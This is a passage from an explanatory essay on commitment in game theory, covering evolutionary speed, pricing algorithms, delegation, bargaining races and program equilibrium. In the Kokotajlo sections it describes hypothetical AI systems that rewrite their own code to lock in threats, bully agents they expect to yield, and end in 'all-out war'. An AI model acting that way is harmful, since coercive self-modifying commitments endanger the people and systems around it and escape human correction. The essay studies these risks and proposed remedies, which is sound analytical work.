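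Insisting becomes more common in one species as long as the share of the other species that insists is below (2 − k)/(3 − k), and less common when it is above. If k is 1.5, this threshold is one third. What happens then depends on where the two species start:

- If only one species starts above a third, it gets its way whatever the speeds.
- If both start above a third, insisting declines in both. When the difference in speed is large, the faster species falls below a third first and gives way.
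- If both start below a third, insisting spreads in both, and a much faster species gets above a third first and wins.

If all starting points are equally likely, both species start above a third in 4/9 of cases and below it in only 1/9, so slowness is an advantage overall. If k is 0, the threshold is two thirds, these proportions reverse, and the faster species has the advantage. Bergstrom and Lachmann show that, in general, the slower species wins from more starting points than the faster one when k is above 1 and from fewer when k is below 1. With the payoffs used earlier for Chicken, the threshold is one half and neither speed is better.

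In a book chapter from the same year, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that slow evolution lets a species commit to threats because it can't change quickly, even if no member intends the commitment. Damore and Gore (2011), in *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions*, explicitly link slow evolution to leadership. When a host evolves much more slowly than the organisms living with it, the result is the same as if the host moved first. They find that this helps the host in mutualisms and hurts it in antagonistic relationships.

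The advantage can also change over time. Veller and colleagues add rare mutations, which occasionally move the species from one equilibrium to the other, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. For small k, a species that evolves more slowly because natural selection on it is weaker does worse at first but better in the long run. For large k, the reverse is true. Slower evolution due to longer generations gives a species no long-run advantage or disadvantage in either case. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, find that rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also shift the advantage from one speed to the other.

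Extortion strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fit the same pattern. According to *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012), extortion can't be the outcome of evolution within a single population, except perhaps a very small one. But when two populations play against each other, it can emerge in the one that evolves more slowly.

### A fast price and a slow rule

An agent can react quickly while following a rule that it rarely changes, as online retailers' pricing algorithms do. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs from five large online retailers. They found that each retailer changed prices at regular intervals. Some updated once a week and others several times an hour, and the faster ones appeared to use automated rules.

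A retailer that updates its prices weekly is committed to each price for a week. If it updates hourly, each price commits it only briefly, but it may still be committed to its pricing algorithm, which is a response function. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models these two commitments separately. Firm A's algorithm can react to firm B's price before B can change it, and A may be unable to reprogram the algorithm for many periods. B maximises its profit in the current period, knowing how the algorithm will react.

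In the main example, production costs nothing and each firm sells 1 − 0.75 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (its rival's price). The table shows the outcomes when A has no speed advantage or can react instantly, and when it has no commitment or full commitment.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither speed nor commitment** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Commitment only** | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
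| **Speed only** | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| **Both** | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| **Collusion** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With commitment alone, A is an ordinary price leader. With speed alone, it is a follower, which is a better position than leading when firms compete on price. With both, A earns more than its share of the profits would be if the two firms colluded, even though B isn't colluding.

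A's algorithm charges 1.93 if B charges 2.15, and otherwise charges whatever is best for A against B's price. B can earn at most about 0.76 at any other price, so it has no reason to depart from 2.15. If A couldn't react until the next period, B could charge 1.31 against A's 1.93 and earn 1.29.

A needs to commit only to the reward in this rule, because it would want to carry out the threat of undercutting B anyway. Once B has charged 2.15, A could raise its profit from 1.21 to 1.44 by cutting its price to 1.38, which would leave B with 0.17. B will charge 2.15 only if it believes that A won't reprogram the algorithm to do this.

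B doesn't have to know about the algorithm. In another version, B sees only its own prices and profits and keeps moving its price in whichever direction raises its profit. If A can react instantly, its best simple rule is to charge about 92 per cent of B's price. When B tries a lower price, A's price falls too, so B gains fewer customers than it otherwise would. B learns to charge 1.73. A then earns about 1.07 and B about 0.87.

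The retailers' data show differences in speed, but the coercive outcome is a prediction of the model. Brown and MacKay also cite evidence from petrol stations. In Germany, prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Another study examined a legal settlement that stopped one retailer from reacting quickly to its rivals, and found that differences in pricing frequency raise prices. Both findings are consistent with the model, but prices could also rise because a fast firm follows a slow one, without any commitment to a rule.

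### Not knowing what the other side has done

A player who can't learn what the other side has committed to can avoid becoming a follower. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that somebody known to be unable to receive messages may have an advantage over somebody who can receive them.

Suppose one of the two friends who prefer different cafés phones the other to say she is going to her favourite, and then the line goes dead. He can't object or tell her that he has already left for his own café, so he does best to join her. If he thought she could still hear him, he might announce that he was going to his café and wait for her there. A dead line can also protect her from threats, since nobody gains by committing to a threat she won't hear about.

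But ignorance alone doesn't ensure that a player gets her way. If a driver in Chicken wears a blindfold, the other driver can't influence him by throwing away the steering wheel. The blindfolded driver may still swerve, though, if both expect him to be cautious. The friend who phoned got her way because she had also told the other where she was going before the line went dead.

Decision theorists discuss a related problem called "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects an agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box containing $1,000. In the variant, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor has done. The agent reasons that the contents can no longer change, so taking both boxes gets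 it an extra $1,000. The predictor can't run the agent's whole program, but it can follow this argument, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

A simpler agent that can't work out what the predictor did, and always takes only the closed box, gets $1,000,000. The powerful agent gets $1,000 because it makes itself a follower by treating the prediction as fixed and responding to it, much as SimulateAndRespond does in Chicken. Simplicity isn't enough to avoid this outcome, because an equally simple agent that always takes both boxes also gets $1,000. Simplicity isn't necessary either, since a powerful agent could do as well as the simple one if it could bind itself to take only the closed box whatever it calculated.

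One objection to treating simplicity as an advantage is that a predictor that is also a player, unlike the one in Newcomb's problem, can choose not to give in. When it reads AlwaysStraight, it could go straight as well. It would lose 1 each time, but this might discourage people from submitting AlwaysStraight. An agent too simple to model the predictor also can't tell whether the predictor will yield, so it may commit itself to a crash.

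### Sending somebody with different preferences

A player who would be tempted to back down can hand the decision to somebody who wouldn't be. Schelling gave the example of openly putting a military commander with known motives in charge. The commander will want to carry out the threat, so nothing has to bind him to it.

In the 1980s, the economists John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Steven Sklivas applied this idea to firms whose owners delegate decisions to managers. In the quantity duopoly from earlier, the price is 120 − q₁ − q₂ and each firm earns 1,600 in simultaneous play. Suppose the owner of firm 1 hires a manager and rewards him as if every unit sold brought in an extra 30. The manager's best response is then (150 − q₂)/2 instead of (120 − q₂)/2. When he and firm 2 choose simultaneously, he produces 60 and firm 2 produces 30. Before paying the manager, firm 1 earns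 1,800, the same as it would earn as a Stackelberg leader.

Firm 2 has to know about the manager's contract. If the contract is secret, changing it can't affect firm 2's output, so the owner has no reason to reward anything except profit. The contract must also be hard to change. Once firm 2 has settled on 30 units, the owner would like her manager to produce 45 instead of 60, which would raise her profit from 1,800 to 2,025. If firm 2 expects her to renegotiate in secret, it will produce 40 units and she will lose her advantage.

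If both owners delegate in this way, each chooses a bonus of 24 per unit. Each firm then produces 48 units and earns 1,152, less than if neither had delegated. In the price duopoly, owners instead want managers who care less about sales than the owners do. If both hire such managers, prices rise to about 4.36 and each firm earns 33.3 instead of 32.

A pricing algorithm is also a delegate, and how firmly it commits its owner depends on who can reprogram it. Online platforms often control how firm the commitment is, because they can decide how often sellers update prices and which software sellers use. Brown and MacKay show that a platform that wants its sellers to make large profits has a reason to let some of them both price quickly and commit.

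### What inflexibility costs

An agent that can't revise its choice in response to an opponent may also be unable to revise it when circumstances change. In the quantity duopoly, suppose the price is S − q₁ − q₂, where S is equally likely to be 120 + z or 120 − z. Firm 1 can commit to 60 units before either firm knows S, or wait until both know it and then choose at the same time as firm 2. If firm 1 commits, firm 2 adjusts to the true S and firm 1 earns an average profit of 1,800. If firm 1 waits, its average profit is 1,600 + z²/9.

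| Possible values of S | Average profit from committing to 60 | Average profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| **120 only** | 1,800 | 1,600 |
| **90 or 150** | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| **70 or 170** | 1,800 | 1,878 |

Waiting is better when z is above about 42. When S is 70, a firm committed to 60 units earns only 300, while a firm that waited earns 544. When S is 170, the committed firm earns slightly more than the one that waited, but not enough to make up for the 244 difference when S is 70.

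A firm can reduce this cost by committing to a rule that allows for the changes it foresees. Brown and MacKay's algorithm, for example, can adjust prices to market conditions as well as to the rival's price. If firm 1 could commit to producing S/2 units, it would earn an average of about 2,113 when S is 70 or 170, more than it would get by either waiting or committing to 60. This would require firm 1 to foresee that S might change, and firm 2 to be able to check that firm 1 was following the rule rather than producing whatever suited it at the time.

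## When both sides try to commit first

In most of the examples so far, only one player could commit. If both can, each may want to commit before learning what the other has done, because after that it can only respond.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that this pressure could lead capable agents into disaster. He considers agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their options and don't care how those options came about. He calls them "bullies", because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

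Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns more, although all of them would be better off if everyone learned more first. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab most of a pot or let it grow. Each player has a reason to grab it just before the other does.

Agents that commit without knowing about each other may make incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks that bullying means asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other thinks it means asking for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in an all-out war.

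The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable definitions of a fair bargain. The first maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the second gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A commits to fight unless it gets 67 and B commits to fight unless it gets 50, they will fight, because their demands add up to 117 units.

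### A race in Chicken

Suppose that before a game of Chicken, each driver can either commit to going straight or wait, without knowing which the other has chosen. A driver who waits then sees whether the other has committed, and swerves if they have. If both wait, they play the randomised equilibrium, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.

| | Commit | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
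| **Wait** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver commits and the other waits, but it gives the drivers no basis for deciding who commits. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability p. The expected payoff is 4(1 − p) from committing and p + 2(1 − p) from waiting, and these are equal when p is 2/3. Both drivers then commit in 4/9 of cases, and each has an expected payoff of 4/3.

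If neither driver could commit, each would expect a payoff of 2, and they would crash a quarter of the time. When both can commit, they crash about 47 per cent of the time, including crashes after both have waited. Neither driver can do better by alone giving up the option to commit, because the other would then commit every time and leave him with 1.

The drivers would commit less often if waiting were worth more. If each gets w when both wait, each commits with probability (4 − w)/(5 − w). For example, if they could rely on each other to swerve when neither had committed, w would be 3, and each would commit half the time, with an expected payoff of 2.

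### Which firm dares to commit

Economists call the same problem endogenous timing, because the players' own choices determine the order of moves. In Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky's 1990 model, two firms can each set a quantity in period 1 or wait until period 2. A firm that moves early doesn't know whether its rival is doing the same, but a firm that waits sees any quantity its rival has already set.

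In the quantity duopoly used earlier, where production is free and the price is 120 − q₁ − q₂, this game has three equilibria in which neither firm randomises. In two of them, one firm commits to 60 units and the other waits and then produces 30. In the third, both commit to 40 in period 1. Hamilton and Slutsky set the third aside because a firm never does worse by waiting than by committing to 40, and sometimes does better. The two remaining equilibria differ only in which firm leads.

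If both firms commit to 60, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. A firm that commits gains 200 if its rival waits (1,800 instead of 1,600) and loses 900 if its rival also commits. If committing to 60 and waiting are the only options, each firm in the symmetric equilibrium commits with probability 2/11, and both commit only about 3 per cent of the time. The incentive to commit is much stronger in Chicken, where a driver gains 2 by committing if the other waits and loses only 1 if the other commits.

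Von Stackelberg thought that theory couldn't settle in general which firm would lead. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, show that it can if one firm has lower costs. Suppose firm 1 now pays 12 for each unit it produces, while firm 2 still pays nothing. Firm 1 would produce 48 units as leader, and firm 2 would produce 66 as leader.

| | Gain from committing if the rival waits | Loss from committing if the rival commits | Commits if the rival's chance of committing is below |
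|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 (higher cost)** | 128 | 729 | 15% |
| **Firm 2 (lower cost)** | 242 | 900 | 21% |

Firm 2 is willing to commit at a level of risk that would deter firm 1. According to Harsanyi and Selten's theory of risk dominance, players who are unsure which of two equilibria to expect will settle on the less risky one. Here, that is the equilibrium in which firm 2 leads. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that the low-cost firm also leads when the firms can commit to any quantity.

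When firms set prices, each would rather follow than lead, so each tries to outwait the other. In *Endogenous Price Leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens find that the low-cost firm again moves first, this time because its rival gains more from following and so is more determined to wait. A two-option table like the one above would give the wrong leader here, because the result depends on the full range of prices each firm thinks the other might commit to.

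Risk dominance is a theory of how players reason when they are uncertain, and they may not reason that way. It also can't determine which firm leads if the firms are identical.

### An experiment with identical firms

In *To commit or not to commit*, Huck, Müller and Normann (1999) tested Hamilton and Slutsky's prediction with 70 students in Berlin. In each round, the computer paired the students at random, and each student chose a quantity and whether to produce it in period 1 or period 2. The payoffs were close to those of a market in which the price is 30 minus total output and each unit costs 6. In that market, two firms that move simultaneously each produce 8 and earn 64. A leader produces 12 and earns 72, and a follower produces 6 and earns 36.

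Thirty of the students played 30 rounds and could choose any whole quantity from 3 to 15. They committed in period 1 61 per cent of the time, but only about one in ten of those commitments was to the leader's quantity of 12. The predicted outcome, with one leader and one follower, occurred in 24 of 445 markets, or 5.4 per cent. Both firms produced 8 in 14.4 per cent of markets, the most common of the outcomes that Huck and colleagues classified.

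The other 40 students played ten rounds with only three quantities to choose from, 6, 8 and 12. Although this game was simpler, the predicted outcome was just as rare, at 5 per cent. Both firms produced 8 in 45 per cent of markets. No two students committed to 12 against each other.

Students were therefore deterred from leading mainly by followers who punished them, rather than by collisions. On 27 occasions in the simpler game, one student committed to 12 while the other waited. The follower produced more than the best response of 6 on 17 of those occasions. A follower who produced 8 instead of 6 gave up 4 units of profit and reduced the leader's profit by 24.

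Followers also became less willing to give way as they gained experience. In the longer game, a follower's most profitable response is to produce half a unit less for each extra unit the leader produces. For each extra unit, followers cut their output by about 0.15 units on average in the first 15 rounds, but raised it by about 0.44 units in the last 15. Students who committed to producing 12 units in that game earned 32.5 on average, compared with 59.4 for those who committed to 8 and 53.5 for those who waited.

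These followers were not the "cowards" of Kokotajlo's argument, and racing against them offered little gain. Because the firms were identical, the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept a leader with lower costs.

### Bargaining with commitments that can fail

The race can be much worse in bargaining, where a player who commits first might take everything. Suppose two people have 10 units to divide. Each can wait or give up 0.1 units to commit to demanding all 10. If only one commits, the other gives in and gets nothing. If both wait, they get 5 each, and if both commit, neither gets any of the 10.

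When the other side waits, committing raises a player's share from 5 to 10. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player waits only 2 per cent of the time, which leaves the other indifferent between committing and waiting. Both commit 96 per cent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.1. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, prove more generally that if binding commitments have a small cost, the unique symmetric equilibrium has a high probability of disagreement. In the only equilibria where neither side randomises, one side gets everything.

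One might expect less conflict if attempts to commit sometimes failed. But if an attempt is certain to succeed, a player who expects the other to make one has no reason to pay for another. If it might fail, a second attempt could win everything. Here are a player's expected payoffs if each attempt succeeds nine times in ten, leaving out the small cost:

| | The other attempts | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
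| **Attempt** | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| **Wait** | 0.5 | 5 |

Attempting to commit is now better whatever the other player does, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players attempt it, and 81 per cent of the time both succeed and get nothing. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* says the main lesson of a later paper by Ellingsen and Miettinen is that clashing commitments may be unavoidable if the players can attempt them only before they negotiate and can't be sure of success.

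If attempts to commit rarely succeed, conflict is less frequent but doesn't disappear. At a success rate of 10 per cent, attempting is still better than waiting, and the players are deadlocked one time in a hundred. Vincent Crawford reached a similar conclusion in 1982 with a model in which each side privately knows how much it would lose by backing down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford found that when large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some possibility of disagreement.

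Commitments that can lapse may cause delay instead of permanent deadlock. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), both sides begin with incompatible commitments that can each lapse at random. They wait until one lapses and then agree. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

The players can avoid the conflict altogether if they know what penalty each would face for backing down. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023), both players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each can stand firm or accept the other's offer, and the penalty for accepting grows the further a player has to retreat. If neither accepts, they try again in the next period.

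No one backs down in equilibrium, because a player who was going to accept the other's offer would have done better to ask for that amount from the start and avoid the loss from backing down. The players may still delay agreement by making incompatible demands and standing firm. But if they know each other well enough to always drop a plan when both would prefer another, they agree at once.

How the players divide the surplus depends on who would find it harder to back down. A player can profitably raise her demand only if she would then stand firm while the other would rather back down. Suppose two equally patient players care only about the amount they get, and backing down costs one of them twice as much per unit as the other. As both costs grow while keeping this ratio, the share of the player with the higher cost approaches two thirds. She gets the advantage of commitment without a conflict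 because each player can predict who would back down.

With more than two bargainers, the outcome can also depend on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyses groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal giving them too little. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if the group needs unanimity, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough. Under majority rule, the others can reach an agreement without a member who demands too much.

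People seem to avoid these collisions better than the theory predicts. In an experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, pairs divided 12 euros in an ultimatum game. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could commit to a minimum share before the offer, and in another, both players could commit at the same time. A selfish responder should demand 10 euros in either version. The proposer can't gain by committing, because she makes the offer and can adjust it to the responder's minimum.

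Responders asked for about half, and their demands were even closer to half when both sides could commit. Proposers also committed to half, although in theory they had no reason to commit at all. In late rounds, almost every pair in both versions reached an agreement, while responders in the ordinary ultimatum game were still rejecting offers. The commitments were compatible because both players had the same idea of a reasonable demand, unlike Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which go to war because they disagree about what is reasonable.

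### Would capable agents see it coming?

The obvious objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that agents clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to foresee the collision and make better commitments. He replies in *The Commitment Races problem* that they would weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of committing sooner, and that the benefit of committing sooner would lead them to commit much earlier than would otherwise be best, when they might not yet be very wise. The race in Chicken supports part of his reply. Both drivers know exactly how likely a collision is, and each still commits two times in three. Foresight would help them only if they could also use it to work out which of them should wait.

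Another objection is that threats, surrender and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could make drastic commitments much more easily than a person, by changing its own code, and more easily convince others that the commitments were real. Some systems might also be hard to retaliate against, or have less reason to care about their reputation. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where there is no government, and that AI systems ought to do better than people in this respect.

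It might also be that an agent who falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but doesn't think we should count on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem and describes his claims as strong but weakly held.

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't have to hurry to commit. If an agent can learn of another's commitment only by simulating it, the agent can think for as long as it likes and commit before it runs the simulation, when it knows of no threat to give in to. The remaining danger is that the two commitments overlap, so the post proposes a way to keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

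Each side commits to demanding a share of a pie and to destroying some of the other's share if the demands conflict. If both demand 51 per cent, each first cuts the other's share to the 49 per cent left by its own demand. It then destroys another half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The process ends with 47 per cent each, so an overlap of 2 points leaves each side with 3 points less than an even split would. If both demand 60 per cent, they end up with 20 per cent each.

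The extra punishment discourages large demands. Without it, someone who demanded 70 per cent would get the full 70 from an opponent who demanded 30, and would still get 49 from one who demanded 51. The punishment reduces that 49 to 28.

The post's author soon withdrew part of this case. On 13 April, the author added that the solution requires both sides to settle on a commitment without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be influenced by it, and gave it a 75 per cent chance of working. Three days later, the author added a correction describing a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could do better by adding an exception to its commitment, to give in to any opponent who committed without knowing about the exception. The agent then gets something from an opponent who won't move, and the exception doesn't seem to encourage such opponents, since by definition they didn't know about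 it. But if agents reason this way, an opponent who commits blindly to an extreme demand wins after all, and the race to commit first may begin again. The author still thought the rule for dividing the pie could stop small overlaps from escalating.

### A delay in which to take it back

*Boomerang* proposes a shared system where agents would publish their commitments, intended to make collisions between commitments reversible. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, the agent that made it files a sealed decision to keep or revoke it, and everyone can read that decision once the delay is over. The decision can depend on what happens to another commitment, but only one that becomes binding earlier.

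In Chicken, with a delay of one minute, it could work like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **0:01** | Driver A publishes a commitment to go straight |
| **0:02** | Driver B, who hasn't seen it yet, publishes the same commitment |
| **0:53** | B files a sealed decision to revoke unless A revokes |
| **0:55** | A files a sealed decision to keep going straight |
| **1:01** | A's delay ends |
| **1:02** | B's delay ends |
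| **After 1:02** | Both open their decisions, A goes straight and B swerves |

B could still choose to go straight unconditionally, hoping to frighten A. But both know that A published first, and only B can base its decision on the other's. This gives them an obvious way to decide who gives in, which the original race lacked. If they follow it and each is equally likely to publish first, both will always try to commit, and each will average 2.5 instead of 4/3.

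The delay also gives them time to find an outcome that is better for both. With the payoffs used here, both could swerve and B could pay A 1.5, which would give A 4.5 instead of 4 and B 1.5 instead of 1. A would agree to this only if B were bound to pay, but B's new promise becomes binding after A has to decide. An extra rule therefore lets B allow A's decision to depend on the later promise, and lets A refuse.

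Several of the rules exist to prevent new races. The delay has a fixed length because agents would hurry to end it early if they could. Filing a sealed decision straight after publishing would suggest that the agent meant to keep its commitment, so agents might have to wait before filing. Sealing the decision prevents an agent from using it to pressure the other during the delay. Revealing it to an opponent would be a mistake, because anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.

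Some problems remain. An agent could announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted third party to seal and file it, which would make the announcement credible without giving anyone the power to cancel. An agent might also ignore an earlier commitment to build a reputation for ruthlessness. If A can keep rejecting B's offers until just before the deadline, the two are playing a repeated ultimatum game and may run out of time. *Boomerang* suggests a cut-off for new offers. Even if all this works, the faster driver gets 4 and the slower one 1, so being quick at the start is still an advantage.

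One commenter objected that a commitment its maker can revoke isn't a commitment, and that whoever moves first would prefer one that binds immediately. Someone replied that the first mover gives up nothing, because her commitment becomes binding while the second mover can still back out. This is true only if the second mover hasn't bound himself some other way. The system therefore has to be the easiest and most credible way to commit, and *Boomerang* calls getting agents to adopt it the biggest challenge.

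The system also needs a record of who published first. Kokotajlo's two AIs changed themselves years before they met, and may have had no shared place to publish. A delay would help them only if each had built one into its own commitment, so that it could still revise its idea of a fair bargain after learning about the other's.

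## Response functions that do not reward the committer

Racing to commit makes sense only if the other side is likely to give way. In Chicken, committing first might gain nothing if the other driver did not best-respond to the commitment.

An agent can respond to the other side, in the sense that its action depends on theirs, without best-responding. SwerveIfStraight, the program that an opponent can exploit by going straight, does both. Here is a program that only responds:

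```
SwerveMostly(action):
    if action is SWERVE: return SWERVE
    otherwise: return SWERVE with probability 0.74,
               and STRAIGHT with probability 0.26
```

Neither line of the program is a best response. If the other driver swerves, the program's owner could get 4 by going straight, but he gets 3. If she goes straight, he could get 1 by always swerving, but he averages 0.74. Yet if she reads the program before she commits, she swerves, which gets each of them 3. Going straight would get her 4 only 74 per cent of the time, an average of 2.96.

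A best-responder chooses its response to each move separately, but an agent that chooses its whole response function at once can make every move it doesn't want slightly worse for the committer than the move it does want, while giving up as little as possible itself.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI risk, has proposed such a rule for the ultimatum game. Suppose the responder thinks an even split of the 10 units is fair. If the proposer demands x > 5 units for herself, the responder accepts with a probability p slightly below 5/x.

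The rule follows from two requirements. The proposer's expected payoff is x·p, which has to stay below the 5 she would get from a fair demand. The responder's is (10 − x)·p, so he wants p to be as high as the first requirement allows. With p rounded down to a whole percentage, the rule looks like this:

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected loss |
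|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **6** | 83% | 4.98 | 3.32 | 1.7 |
| **7** | 71% | 4.97 | 2.13 | 2.9 |
| **8** | 62% | 4.96 | 1.24 | 3.8 |
| **9** | 55% | 4.95 | 0.55 | 4.5 |

A demand of 9 destroys 45 per cent of the total on average. A proposer who reads the rule before committing won't make that demand, because no demand gets her more than 5 on average. She offers an even split, he accepts, and they destroy nothing.

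A proposer who has already bound herself to demand 9, without reading anything, can't be deterred. The responder then averages 0.55, although he could have had 1 by accepting. Two simpler rules give a sense of whether that is a good bargain:

| Responder's rule | Payoff if the proposer reads it | Payoff if she is bound to demand 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept anything above 0** | 1 | 1 |
| **Refuse every demand above 5** | 5 | 0 |
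| **Yudkowsky's rule** | 5 | 0.55 |

Yudkowsky's rule beats accepting everything if more than about one proposer in ten reads it. Flat refusal needs one in five.

The rule works only if the responder's answer depends on what the proposer demands and not on how she came to demand it. If he made an exception and always accepted demands from proposers who hadn't read his rule, he would save 0.45 each time he met one. But a proposer who knew about the exception would get 9 by not reading the rule and 5 by reading it, so she would avoid reading it.

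The responder also has to know what his surrender is worth to the committer. If she can hide that, he can't work out the right probability of surrendering, and refusing outright is the only sure way to deny her a profit.

### How often people refuse

Economists have run the ultimatum game with people since the early 1980s. Proposers typically offer around 40 per cent of the total, and responders refuse roughly half of the offers below 20 per cent. At that rate, a proposer who demands 9 out of 10 gets about 4.5 on average, so she would do better offering an even split. A responder following Yudkowsky's rule refuses such a demand 45 per cent of the time, which is close to the rate at which people refuse it.

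People are more lenient towards small departures from equality. They rarely refuse an offer of 4, whereas a responder following the rule refuses it 17 per cent of the time. If responders accept nine such offers in ten, a proposer who demands 6 gets 5.4 on average, which may partly explain why offers average closer to 4 than 5.

Responders in these experiments presumably don't calculate probabilities. Anger at a stingy offer is enough to produce a similar response function, even in a single anonymous game, where refusing can't build a reputation. The students in the Berlin duopoly experiment punished leaders in much the same way.

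### What program games can sustain

SwerveMostly leads its reader to an outcome where each driver gets 3. Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on program equilibrium includes a theorem about which outcomes programs can sustain in general, and Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a broader version in 2010. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games that was widely known in the field before anyone published it.

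A player's security level, or maxmin value, is the highest payoff he can guarantee himself. In a game between two players who can randomise, it is also the lowest payoff the other player can hold him to. By the theorem, a program equilibrium can produce any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least his security level. In Tennenholtz's version the two programs randomise separately, while the later version also covers outcomes that require them to randomise together. No program equilibrium can give a player less than his security level, because he could always submit a program that guarantees it.

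The proof consists of writing programs that each check whether the opponent's program is the expected one. If it is, the program plays its part in the chosen outcome. Otherwise, it does whatever holds the opponent to his security level. In Chicken, where the security level is 1, both players could submit "swerve if the other program is a copy of this one, otherwise go straight". They then get 3 each, and a player who submitted anything else would get at most 1.

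Requiring an exact copy is fragile, since one extra space in the text would cause a crash. Duclaux and colleagues describe a sturdier program for the prisoner's dilemma called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. It never cooperates with a defector, provided that the proof system proves only true statements. If the length limit is high enough, two copies of DupocBot both find the proof and cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

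DupocBot doesn't best-respond to its opponent's action, because it would get more by defecting against a cooperator. Its action still depends on the opponent, and no opponent can exploit it.

Responsive agents can get fair outcomes, but the theorem also allows many unfair ones. In Chicken, one driver can get 4 and the other 1. In the ultimatum game, both security levels are 0, so programs can sustain any split from 10–0 to 0–10. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium of the original game in which neither player randomises remains an equilibrium of the program game. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, alongside cooperation between two DupocBots.

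Their experiments offer some evidence about which equilibrium emerges in the prisoner's dilemma. Each program had only partial information about its opponent, and successful programs became more common over time. The more the programs could learn about one another, the more cooperation emerged. But in that game both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Chicken and the ultimatum game, the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, and greater transparency doesn't determine which of them should give way.

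### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Yudkowsky's rule starts from a fair split, but the two sides may honestly disagree about what is fair. His 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* addresses this problem by proposing that an agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would in a bargain the agent considers fair.

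His example is a prisoner's dilemma played for four rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation gives both players 3, mutual defection gives both 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Cooperating throughout therefore gives each player 12, and defecting throughout gives each 8. Suppose the opponent will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if the first player cooperates in all four. The first player would get 9 and the opponent 14. That is better for the first player than 8, but a player known to accept it would never be offered anything better. A bargain worth 10 to the first player and 11 to the opponent is safe to accept, because the opponent would have got 12 under the fair arrangement, in which both cooperate in every round. The occasional refusals in the ultimatum game likewise bring the other side's payoff below the fair level.

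Two agents who follow the principle can each list bargains, starting with the one they consider fair. Each later entry is more unfair to the list's author and also worse for the other agent. Unless one of them has a very lopsided idea of fairness, the two lists should have a bargain in common. Both agents lose something by accepting it, but far less than they would in a fight.

One commenter on the post suggested giving each side what the other considers its fair share. In the earlier example based on Kokotajlo's two AI systems, A thinks that 67 of the 100 units should go to A, while B thinks each should get 50. Under the commenter's scheme, A gets 50 and B gets 33, which wastes 17 units but avoids war. If B instead treated the demand for 67 as an ultimatum and followed the probabilistic rule, it would accept about three times in four, so A would average just under 50 and B about 25.

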